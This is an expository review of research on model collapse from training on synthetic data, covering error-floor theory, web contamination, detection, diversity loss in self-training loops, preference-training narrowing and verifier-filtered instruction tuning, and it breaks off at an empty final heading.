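With c² = 1 and p = 10%, the error can't fall below 0.01. In the earlier example with ten features, training would approach that floor at around 1,000 examples. If only one label in a thousand were synthetic, the floor would be 0.000001, and training would need around ten million examples to approach it. Any fixed share of synthetic labels creates a floor, but if the share is small, the floor may be too low to matter.

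In the loop that Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed, the generator learns from the same kind of data as its successors. Raising T from 111 to 1,011 cuts every model's error tenfold, including that of the models that produce the synthetic labels, so more data per round continues to help. Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on whether the generator improves as the developer collects more data.

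*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends this idea to several models that train on one another's output. A model collapses if its training data can be traced back, through any chain of other models, to an unstable source, but not if it trains entirely on the output of a stable model.

### New human data in every round

The web gains new human writing as well as new generated text. Turgeman and Tirer, whose bell-curve analysis allows for this, also give an exact condition for recovery. Let r_t be the share of real samples in round t's batch, b_t the size of the batch and N_t the size of the pool after adding it. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if the sum

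r₁b₁/N₁ + r₂b₂/N₂ + r₃b₃/N₃ + …

grows without limit. Each term is the fraction of the pool that consists of newly added real data. With equal batches, b_t/N_t is roughly 1/t, which is why any constant share of real data is enough. Even a share that shrinks like 1/log t is enough, but one that shrinks like 1/√t is not.

If less than half of each batch is generated, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, as it would with real data alone, so doubling the data halves the error. If more than half is generated and the real share is a constant r, the error falls only as N^(−2r). Halving it then takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is generated, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99% is. In one example with 90% generated data, the error rose by 25% before it began to fall.

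Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on small photographs, pooling real and generated pictures without labels or quality checks. When a quarter of each new batch was generated, quality improved at almost the same rate as in the all-real series. With only generated pictures, quality never rose above the first model's, but it did not deteriorate without limit. When the share of generated pictures was high, quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that a better model or training procedure might remove this plateau.

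Bakshi and Chakraborty consider a loop that replaces its data each round but always includes a share r of new human samples. If the sample size stays fixed and large, the error levels off at about

1 / ( 1 − (1 − r)² )

times the first model's. That is 1.3 times for a half share and 5.3 times for a tenth. If each round's sample is larger than the last and grows without limit, the error goes to zero for any fixed r.

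The analyses agree once the treatment of the data is clear:

| Analysis | Older data | New human data | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Replaced | None | Grows without limit |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Kept | None | At most 1.65 times the first model's |
| Barzilai and Shamir, smooth models | Kept | None | Stays small if batches are large enough |
| Barzilai and Shamir, special non-smooth models | Kept | None | Can become large within a few rounds |
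| Dohmatob and colleagues | Single round | Fixed share | Stops falling as the data grows |
| Bakshi and Chakraborty, fixed sample size | Replaced | Fixed share | Levels off above the first model's |
| Turgeman and Tirer | Kept | Fixed share | Falls to zero, slowly if the share is small |

### Eight definitions of collapse

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues trained image generators on a fixed set of real faces plus accumulating synthetic ones. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures doubled by the fifth model and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same plot and concluded that accumulation had avoided collapse because the error had stopped growing.

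*Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse*, a position paper by Schaeffer and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives this account. It lists eight definitions of model collapse, drawn from 28 papers. The results Gerstgrasser and colleagues got when they kept the old data count as collapse under some of these definitions but not others.

| Definition of collapse | Results when the old data was kept |
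|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | No |
| Average error is any higher than with real data alone | Yes for faces; probably for stories, given equal training |
| Average error grows without limit | No in the regression, and no sign of it in the stories |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | No, though generated faces became less varied |
| Extra data improves the model by less than usual | Not tested directly |
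| Whole categories vanish or blur together | No sign of it in the faces |
| Rare cases disappear | Glasses became rare in faces; not measured in stories |
| Impossible or invented data appears | Not measured; the sample stories look normal |

Schaeffer and colleagues judge an experiment by how closely it resembles the pretraining of leading models, where computing power and data sets are growing, data quality is improving, and synthetic text is accumulating alongside human text. Under these conditions, they expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error, but they do expect models to lose rare data, though they can't say how much or how fast. They also think synthetic data may change how much models gain from larger training sets.

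Schaeffer and colleagues also apply their test to proofs that collapse is avoidable. Some of these proofs assume that each model starts training from its predecessor's weights, which keeps the two models close. The researchers know of no leading model that was pretrained this way. The objection is weaker for fine-tuning, since many self-training loops do start from the previous model's weights.

The paper acknowledges that readers may dispute its conditions or care about settings other than pretraining, and that caution may do less harm than letting the web fill with poor text. Barzilai and Shamir object more directly that the claim about accumulation holds only under certain assumptions about the models. Their counterexamples are too contrived to suggest that collapse is likely, but they show that keeping the old data does not by itself guarantee against it. The forecast about average error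 seems well supported for pretraining, but it is less reassuring for a developer who fine-tunes on a small, fixed amount of mostly generated text.

### How much of the web is generated

Turgeman and Tirer's threshold of one half applies to each new batch, so the share of generated text among new pages matters more than its share of the whole web. Nobody has a precise figure. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) write that developers must assume any large web crawl is contaminated to an unknown degree.

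The available numbers are rough and old. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's models produced about 100 billion words a day, which Schaeffer and colleagues put at a thousandth of humanity's output. Use has grown a lot since, but much of what chatbots write is never made public. A 2024 study by Brooks and colleagues found signs of machine writing in about 5% of newly created English Wikipedia articles. Bakshi and Chakraborty cite it for their statement that language models contributed to 5% of Wikipedia, but the figure covers only the new articles.

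Leading models have kept improving as generated text has spread. Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and each set presumably contained more machine-written text than the last. This is only weak evidence that contamination is harmless, because computing power grew and filtering improved over the same period, which could have hidden any damage.

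Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. In 2024 Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, largely on generated text, and it outscored its teacher model, GPT-4o, on some science and mathematics tests. Microsoft carefully selected and filtered that text and mixed it with human writing, so the result does not show what repeated, unchecked training would do at the same scale.

### Keeping, weighting and detecting

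The simplest remedy is to keep the human text collected before chatbots became common, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading companies already have it. New human writing adds information about later events, which the older text lacks, and independent evidence for correcting the model's earlier errors.

If a developer can tell human text from generated text, the two can carry different weights in training. Suppose each round brings equal batches of new human data and model output, the developer discards all older data, and the task is to estimate an average. If the human batch has weight w, the long-run error, relative to using the human batch alone, is

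( w² + (1 − w)² ) / ( w(2 − w) )

Equal weights give an error of 0.67. The best choice, w ≈ 0.618 (the reciprocal of the golden ratio), gives 0.62. Generated data helps here because the latest model has learned from earlier human batches that the developer no longer has. Turgeman and Tirer cite work by He, Xu and Cheng on the best weights for such loops, but object that this weighting requires labels developers don't have. Giving flawed examples less weight also lowers the floor that Dohmatob and colleagues found, but only a weight that shrinks towards zero as the data grows would eliminate it.

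Detection could supply the labels. Let r be the share of human text, a the fraction of human text that a detector wrongly discards and b the fraction of generated text that it wrongly keeps. Bakshi and Chakraborty show that the human share after filtering is

r(1 − a) / ( r(1 − a) + (1 − r)b )

With r = 10% and both error rates at 10%, filtering raises the human share to 50%. It also discards 82% of the corpus, including a tenth of the human text. If that human text comes mainly from unusual writers, the filter will remove some of the variety it is meant to protect.

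Better generators make detection harder. If the probability that a text falls in any given set differs by at most 0.2 between human writing and model output, no detector can bring a + b below 0.8. Generated text this close to human writing should also do less damage. In Turgeman and Tirer's bell-curve example, perfect detection multiplied the effective amount of data by about a thousand when 90% to 95% of each batch was generated and the pool held a million samples. When less than half was generated, the benefit stayed bounded however large the pool became.

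Watermarks are another way to identify generated text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists them among the remedies, but they work only if the generator's developer adds a detectable pattern. A developer can also judge text by its quality instead of its origin, and *Escaping Collapse* (2025) analyses how much of this curation a training loop needs to keep improving.

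SynthSentry, the tool that Myakala and colleagues built, scores a whole corpus instead of single documents, so that errors on individual documents can average out. It measures vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare word sequences and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. It then compares these measurements with those from a sample of text written before generative models were common. Legal, medical and programming text is naturally repetitive and can look machine-written, and with a simple threshold the tool raised four times as many false alarms as intended. Better calibration brought the false alarm rate close to its target.

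In a small fine-tuning test, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from contaminated data, so they could not show that removing it helps. They found a risk of harm when they removed more text than models had generated.

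## Self-training loops in small models: how output diversity falls

A model can predict human writing almost as well as before while its own writing becomes more uniform, so some researchers measure output diversity directly.

### Words, syntax and meaning

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) made the first broad measurements of this kind in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a larger relative of OPT-125M, to write news summaries, scientific abstracts or short stories, and ran the loop for six rounds. The text from each round replaced all earlier training data without being checked by a verifier, and every round started from the original weights.

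The researchers measured word variety with distinct-3, the three-word version of distinct-2. For syntax, they used a parser to turn each sentence into a tree showing which words depend on which, then averaged the distance between trees. For meaning, they averaged the distance between embeddings. The table gives scores in percent for human text, the first model (trained on human text) and the sixth model.

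| Task | Words | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Variety of meaning hardly changed. In the stories, most of the loss of word variety happened in the first model, before any generated text entered the training data, so the loop did not cause that part of the loss.

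Guo, Shang and colleagues conclude that diversity falls fastest in the most creative task, story writing. The syntax scores partly support this, but the word scores do not. Between the first and sixth models, distinct-3 fell by 13% for stories, 28% for summaries and 39% for abstracts. The sampling temperature also differed, at 0.7 for stories, 0.5 for abstracts and 0.3 for summaries. Because low temperatures speed up the loss of diversity, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the sampling.

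Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, looked at which forms disappear first. They ran ten rounds with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, again with a reset start and replaced data. In the unfiltered Llama runs, the rarest quarter of 50 sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity and the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions and clefts ("It was Mary who left"), survived for 4.2 rounds on average, compared with 8.7 for ordinary grammatical patterns. Rare irregular verbs became regular by the third round ("wrung" became "wringed"), while "went" mostly survived all ten.

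### A random seed that repeats

These losses look like the gradual disappearance of rare items expected from finite sampling. Some language models collapse much faster, repeating whole phrases within a few rounds. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traces one such collapse to the software that generated the text.

One study ran self-training loops on eight public base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, the model continued 4,200 short openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. A simple filter removed very short or repetitive texts, and the first 2,100 that passed became the training set. The filter judged each text on its own, so a phrase that recurred across many texts could pass. A fresh copy of the base model then trained on the set for one pass, so neither weights nor training data carried over from earlier rounds.

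Their main measure, u4, is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct across 800 texts. They also measured how unlikely the texts were under another model, GPT-2-large, and how far the average embedding moved.

The texts came from vLLM, a program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. It divides each token's probability by its random number and outputs the token with the largest result. When the draws are independent, each token's chance of being chosen equals its probability. vLLM computes the random numbers from a starting number called a seed. If a developer submits a batch of prompts with a single seed, every prompt gets the same random numbers at each step.

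Suppose a token has probability p in every text and its draw is x. Averaged over the draws of the other tokens, it wins with probability

exp( −x(1 − p)/p )

A word with probability p = 10% and a lucky draw of 0.05 is chosen in about 64% of the texts. If training on those texts raises p to 20% and the next round repeats the seed, the word is chosen in 82%. With p = 20% and a draw of 1, it would be chosen in 2%. Repeating the seed therefore favours the same words at the same positions in every round, and training raises their probability each time.

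Liu and Han separated the two properties of the seed by testing all four combinations on two models. The table shows u4 before training and after three rounds.

| Seed shared by all prompts | Seed repeated each round | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
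| No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Reusing seeds is therefore harmless here if each prompt has its own. Diversity falls rapidly only when prompts share a seed and that seed is reused across rounds. Using a new shared seed each round mostly prevents this, though after eight rounds the phrase "British Army Chief General" still appeared in 15% of StableLM-3B's texts.

The damage is also in the model's weights, so changing the sampler afterwards only partly repairs it. When Liu and Han sampled from the damaged StableLM-2-1.6B with a separate seed for each prompt, u4 recovered to 0.82, but a phrase that had appeared in every text under the shared seed still appeared in 46% of texts.

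### Differences between models

The same procedure affected the eight models very differently. The last column shows the texts' perplexity under GPT-2-large after three rounds with separate seeds, as a multiple of the starting value.

| Model | u4, shared repeated seed | u4, separate seeds | Perplexity, separate seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-3B | 0.045 | 1.000 | 1.7 times |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.070 | 0.996 | 3.1 times |
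| Minitron-4B | 0.099 | 0.999 | 1.9 times |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 0.157 | 0.999 | 1.5 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.280 | 0.992 | 3.5 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.285 | 0.981 | 2.6 times |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.377 | 0.999 | 1.3 to 2 times |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.969 | 0.999 | 1.9 times |

With separate seeds, u4 scores were near-perfect even though some models' output had degraded. By the third round, 93% of Granite's texts contained long runs of brackets and other symbols. The two Qwen models drifted into word lists and switched languages. These texts scored as diverse on u4 because the nonsense differed from one to the next, so a diversity score needs to be paired with a measure of quality.

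Liu and Han could not explain why some models are much more vulnerable to collapse than others. In a panel of 13 models that fed one pool, those whose first texts already shared many openings under a common seed tended to keep more diversity, although one might expect them to collapse the most.

With separate seeds, StableLM-2-1.6B kept u4 near 1 through five rounds, whether each round started from the base weights or from the previous round's model. Most conditions in the study were run only once, although three models showed the same contrast between shared and separate seeds when run with a second seed.

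### What the seed means for earlier results

A rapid loss of word variety is weak evidence about models in general unless the researchers sampled each text independently. Liu and Han found a related fault in the published code of *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan and colleagues' comparison of replaced, accumulated and subsampled data. The code sends vLLM 64 identical empty prompts with one seed and requests 64 texts from each, so only 64 of the resulting 4,096 texts are distinct. In one round of the released Gemma-2-27B data, three quarters of the rows are texts that each occur 54 to 60 times.

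Such a batch contains no more information than a batch 1/64 its size, so rare phrases should vanish much sooner. The recount does not show how much of the reported decline the duplicates caused. If all the conditions shared this fault, the ranking of the three data-handling methods may well hold, but the reported speed of decline would be unreliable.

The random seed cannot explain the OPT-125M result, because that experiment used beam search, which makes no random draws. Other studies may have avoided the seed problem by accident, since Hugging Face's standard sampling function draws separately for each text in a batch.

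The way a model samples its outputs can cause drift even if training is perfect. Masked diffusion models fill in several missing words at once, choosing each independently. If a model should write "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, choosing the two words independently produces "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. Han (2026), in *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained two such models on their own answers to school mathematics problems for four rounds. Under the usual rule, which keeps the words the model is most confident about, the answers grew more alike. Accuracy also fell unless a filter removed wrong answers.

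### Several models and one pool of text

Text on the web comes from many models, but mixing models did not always preserve variety in Liu and Han's experiment. They pooled equal contributions from SmolLM2-1.7B and the two StableLM models, then trained a fresh copy of each on the pool. With a shared, repeated seed, SmolLM2 kept a u4 score of 0.96, while the StableLM models collapsed to 0.24 and 0.14, a little better than they did alone. With separate seeds, all three stayed above 0.99.

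Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, gave two models different private data: science questions for one and school mathematics for the other. Both also had the same collection of books. In each round, the models continued prompts from their private data, and the outputs went unchecked into a shared pool. Each model then continued training from its previous weights on a mixture of its original data and this pool. The researchers discarded text generated in earlier rounds.

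After 15 rounds of training on data that was half generated text, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that started with science had cut its loss on mathematics from 2.0 to 1.4. The model that started with mathematics had cut its loss on science from 3.7 to 3.0. Each kept nearly all its ability on its own task. With only original data, both models got worse at the other's task, and with only generated text, they got worse at their own. The pool of generated text helped because it carried knowledge from each model's private data, which the other had never seen.

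The two models' outputs also grew more alike. The average cosine similarity of their embeddings, where 1 is the maximum, rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science prompts and from 0.50 to 0.64 on the books. Some convergence is unavoidable when two models learn the same subject. Even training on original data alone raised the similarity on the books to 0.59, because both models kept training on the books. These figures compare the two models, so they do not show whether either model's own answers became less varied.

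### Social bias over five rounds

A loop that favours common patterns might also strengthen stereotypes. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B and 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. In each of five rounds, the model wrote biographies that replaced the old ones, and no verifier checked them. It either continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography or wrote a new one after seeing three examples.

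To measure bias, they gave the model biographies and asked it to choose between each person's profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they calculated the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, then took the root mean square of these differences. This gap was 13.2 percentage points at the start of the loop.

| Start of each round | How the model wrote | Largest gap | Gap after round 5 |
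|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | From a real opening | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued | From three examples | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Reset | From a real opening | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Reset | From three examples | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Bias grew in all four loops at first, but in one it then returned almost to its starting level, probably in part because the model had become worse at the task for everyone. By then its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80% to 72%, and its general knowledge score was 24.6%, about what guessing gives on four-option questions.

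Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias rises before ordinary signs of collapse appear. The first-round results support this claim. With real openings and a continued start, the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 while the knowledge score barely moved. They also cite falling perplexity, but this is much weaker evidence because they measured it on each round's own training data. Training on increasingly predictable text will lower perplexity on that text even as the model deteriorates.

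### How preference training narrows answers in one round

Models also lose variety without a self-training loop. Because RLHF raises an answer's probability exponentially with its reward, a slight preference for one style can make the trained model use that style far more often than the preference justifies.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but gave substantially less varied answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that current models repeat themselves on open-ended questions and that different models often give very similar answers. Because it studied finished models, it cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of shared data.

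Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing token by token with the branching factor,

B = exp( H / N )

where H is the entropy of the model's possible answers and N is their length in tokens. B is the effective number of choices at each step. With B = 3, ten tokens allow about 59,000 equally likely continuations; with B = 1.2, they allow about six. In the Llama models they tested, alignment training usually reduced B by a factor of 2 to 5. At the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

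The base model already seems capable of producing much of this concentration. Yang and colleagues generated answers with the base version of Llama-3-70B, but used a small aligned model to supply a word wherever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came near the beginning of the answer, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. An opening such as "Sure" leads into a style of answer that is already predictable for the base model, much as a few opening words can lead a model to refuse.

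Supervised fine-tuning often reduces diversity more than preference training does. In one series of models tested on story writing, supervised fine-tuning reduced B from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then reduced it only to 2.17. In OLMo-2, the supervised stage had the larger effect on the 7-billion-parameter model, while DPO had the larger effect on the 13-billion-parameter model. Studies that start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning therefore miss part of the loss of diversity.

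The branching factor measures variety in tokens rather than ideas, so a model that uses fixed phrases for varied content can score low. The measured difference between base and aligned models also depends on the sampling settings. On science questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the aligned version.

### Why keeping only the best answer is worse over several rounds

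Suppose a model has ten good answers to a prompt, each with a probability of 10%, and a verifier ranks them in a fixed order. In each round, the developer samples four answers, keeps the highest-ranked and trains the model to reproduce the kept answers in exactly their new proportions. The top answer is missing from a sample of four with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, so its share rises to 34%. In the next round it is missing with probability 0.66⁴, or 19%. After k rounds, the share of all the other answers together is

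0.9^(4^k)

| Round | Share of the top answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 34% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 81% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.01 |

Ranking ignores how much better one answer is than another, so this happens even if the best answer is barely better than the worst. With 32 samples, as Lin and colleagues used for rejection sampling, the top answer would reach 97% in one round. If the verifier only removed bad answers and the developer kept all the rest, the ten good answers would stay equally likely, apart from sampling error.

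### Protecting diversity and its cost

Giving each prompt its own seed is the least disruptive remedy, since it prevents the fast collapse without changing what any single answer looks like. Other changes to sampling have drawbacks. With separate seeds, StableLM-2-1.6B's u4 fell from 0.991 to 0.916 over six rounds at a temperature of 0.7, while it stayed at 0.999 for five rounds at a temperature of 1. But the higher temperature made the text much less predictable from the start, with a perplexity of 93 instead of 22.

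The drawback is easier to see on questions with right answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped excluding the least likely tokens, accuracy on science and mathematics questions fell from 63.0% to 50.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

They also recommend branching into different answers early, because accuracy fell when they resampled the rest of an answer from its 25th or 200th token. That evidence is hard to interpret. Resampling the ending from the same model with the same sampling settings should not change average accuracy, so something else in the set-up must have caused the drop.

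Another approach is to reward variety during training. Adding λ times the entropy of the answers to the RLHF objective changes the best model to one that gives each answer a probability proportional to

( π_ref(y)^β · exp r(y) )^(1/(β + λ))

If the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1, the better answer has a probability of 73% without the bonus and 62% with λ = 1. The effective number of answers therefore rises from 1.8 to 1.9, while the average reward falls from 0.73 to 0.62. The bonus also makes rare nonsense more likely, since entropy does not depend on the quality of the answers.

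*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), by Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, addresses this by using a rare, high-quality answer as the preferred one in each training pair and a common, low-quality answer as the rejected one. They reported 74.6% more diversity in stories, with win rates similar to those of standard methods. Repeating preference training on fresh answers may also help. In the series that Yang and colleagues tested, iterative DPO kept more variety than a single stage did.

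Filtering can preserve or reduce diversity, depending on the filter's criteria. Guo, Shang and colleagues discarded the 20% of generated stories that a classifier scored as least grammatically acceptable, and diversity fell much faster. Guo, Wu and Yiu kept the 70% of passages that a larger model rated best on whether a reader could answer questions about the passage, whether its statements agreed, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. After ten rounds, irregular verb forms had declined by 15% instead of 43%. Keeping a random 70% preserved the link between sentence structure and meaning no better than not filtering. An acceptability filter favours ordinary sentences, but an unusual sentence can pass a comprehension test if it is clear.

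Guo, Shang and colleagues added a new batch of human stories in every round, about one for every four generated stories, but this only slightly slowed the decline in diversity. In the OPT-125M experiment, a 10% share of original text was enough to keep the rise in perplexity small. A developer who monitors only perplexity could therefore conclude that a mixture is safe while the model's writing continues to become less diverse.

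## Repeated instruction tuning with checked answers

Most of the loops described so far either trained on everything the model wrote or filtered it for style. Mathematics and science questions allow a stricter filter, because a developer can check whether an answer is right. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this kind on five open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. In each round, the model wrote new questions and a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, checked the answers. The researchers added 500 checked examples to the human-written ones and all earlier batches, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool. Keeping the earlier data and restarting from the original model each round make severe collapse unlikely.

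### Strong skills improve while weak ones decline

A simple version of this loop hardly changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's overall accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which was 78.3% before training and 78.0% after five rounds. Individual skills changed more. Luo and colleagues estimated that the model got better at problems about data and money, where it was already strong, and worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. They found similar patterns in physics, harder mathematics and graduate-level science, and call this a polarization of competence.

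Their estimates come from DINA, a statistical model that educational researchers use to infer skills from test results. A language model first tags each question with the skills it requires. DINA then assumes that a student with all of those skills answers correctly except for an occasional slip, and that a student who lacks any of them answers correctly only by guessing. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to calculate the probability that the student has mastered each skill.

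Researchers normally estimate the chances of a slip and a guess from many students. Luo and colleagues had one "student" at a time, so they set both at 10%, which can make the results very sensitive to a few answers. Suppose 100 questions require only algebra, and mastery starts at even odds. Each right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each wrong answer divides them by 9. With 52 right answers, the odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favour of mastery, and with 48 they are 6,561 to 1 against. Four questions can change a skill's classification from mastered to missing, so part of the polarization may come from the measure. Luo and colleagues describe the scores as a heuristic for steering the loop. Accuracy on each skill would be better evidence that the weak skills declined.

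### How KITE chooses its questions

The researchers' remedy, KITE, directs each round at the weak skills:

1. Find weaknesses. DINA picks out the skills with low estimated mastery, and the program turns them into short descriptions.
2. Write problems for them. The current model writes 2,000 questions aimed at those skills.
3. Keep the uncertain ones. The model answers each question ten times. The program discards questions on which the answers differ very little or very much, and selects 500 of the rest.
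4. Check the answers. gpt-5-mini reads each question with the model's draft answer, tidies the draft if it is right and replaces it if it is wrong.
5. Train. A fresh copy of the original model learns from the human data and every batch so far.

When the model writes questions, KITE multiplies each token's probability by r^0.75, where r is the token's rank, and rescales the results. Three tokens with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% would become about 69%, 22% and 10%. This makes the questions less formulaic, but it also makes the 10,000th-ranked token a thousand times more likely relative to the top-ranked token.

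The uncertainty score in the third step is

−log Σ w_i · w_j · exp( −d_ij² / m )

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers, w is the weight of an answer (likelier answers count for more), d is the distance between two answers' embeddings and m is the median squared distance. If all the answers are the same, the score should be zero. But m comes from the same ten answers, so the overall size of their differences cancels out. Ten equally weighted answers that lie equally far apart score 0.84, whether they are paraphrases or contradict one another. As printed, the formula measures how the answers cluster more than how strongly they disagree.

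### The size of the gains

The table shows average accuracy on four tests after five rounds. "Human data" means training only on the human-written examples. In Self-Instruct, the model writes new tasks from a few samples. "Weak skills only" targets weaknesses but skips the uncertainty filter. All the synthetic methods used the same verifier.

| Model | Start | Human data | Self-Instruct | Weak skills only | KITE |
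|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 71.79 | 72.86 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 60.90 | 61.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 47.63 | 48.44 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 44.57 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 58.39 | 59.19 |

KITE scored highest with every model, but it beat human data by only 0.7 to 1.0 points. With KITE, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct answered 413 questions correctly on a 500-question mathematics test, compared with 408 with human data. On the 198 science questions of GPQA, it answered 83 correctly with KITE and 82 with human data. Luo and colleagues claim a clear advantage only on GSM8K, where the gap exceeded the variation between random seeds for all five models.

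Even that variation is uncertain. The scores are supposed to be averages over three seeds, yet all 35 scores on the 500-question test correspond to a whole number of correct answers. A set of three-run averages would usually include some fractional numbers of correct answers. If the table shows single runs, the small differences are less reliable than the error bars indicate.

Choosing the right skills seems to matter most. Removing that step lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below its starting point, while removing the change to the token probabilities lowered it only to 44.9. Luo and colleagues did not estimate the skills again after training with KITE, so they have not shown that the weak ones recovered. In a longer run, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept improving on all four tests for nine rounds, though by less each time.

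### What the verifier adds

Any verifier adds information by separating right answers from wrong ones. The verifier in Luo and colleagues' loop adds more because gpt-5-mini also writes the correct answer whenever the student model fails.

The improvement might therefore be ordinary learning from a stronger model. Luo and colleagues reply that Self-Instruct used the same verifier and still scored below human data. This shows that a stronger model's answers are not enough on arbitrary questions. But KITE selects questions on which the student is unsure, where it can learn the most from a stronger model. More effective learning from the stronger model would therefore also explain the results, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some of this occurs.

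Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied verifiers that can only accept or reject. Suppose a share p of a model's answers is wrong, and the verifier accepts a fraction φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones. Right answers form a majority of the accepted set if (1 − p)φ is larger than pψ, or

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues study a simple classifier with two possible labels and unlimited data. They prove that training on the accepted labels produces a perfect classifier below this threshold, but above it the classifier gets every label wrong.

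If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the threshold for the share of wrong answers is 1/(1 + 0.2/0.9), or about 82%. When 60 of 100 answers are wrong, the verifier keeps 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so three quarters of the training set is correct. When 90 are wrong, it keeps 9 right and 18 wrong, so two thirds of the training set is wrong. Without a verifier, the threshold is 50%. Only the ratio of ψ to φ matters, so a verifier that accepts 9% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones works just as well if the developer can generate ten times as many answers.

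Feng and colleagues tested the idea in single rounds that trained only on generated answers. They first taught a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to calculate the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of 5 × 5 matrices. It was right 20% of the time. When beam search produced 50 candidates, at least one was right for 60% of the matrices, but the most probable candidate was right for only 19%, so the model often failed to pick out correct answers it had produced.

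New transformers trained from scratch on ten million unchecked predictions did worse than the first model. Filtering the predictions with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. Imperfect verifiers began to help when their threshold reached about 0.65, which Feng and colleagues describe as close to the first model's error rate. But that rate was 80%, so filtering helped at a lower threshold than the theory predicts. The theory is probably too pessimistic for tasks with many possible answers, where the wrong answers differ from each other and so do not train the model toward any single one.

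A better model is not always a better verifier. In a second experiment, Llama-2-7B wrote summaries of news articles, and a Llama 3 model that was better at summarising selected the summaries that were most predictable to it. Training on this selection worked about as well as training on a random one. Training on Llama 2's own selection worked better and even improved on the original model, partly because Llama 2 had been trained on an eighth of the articles and now chose from summaries of all of them, so the loop still took in new human writing.

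### Models that judge their own answers

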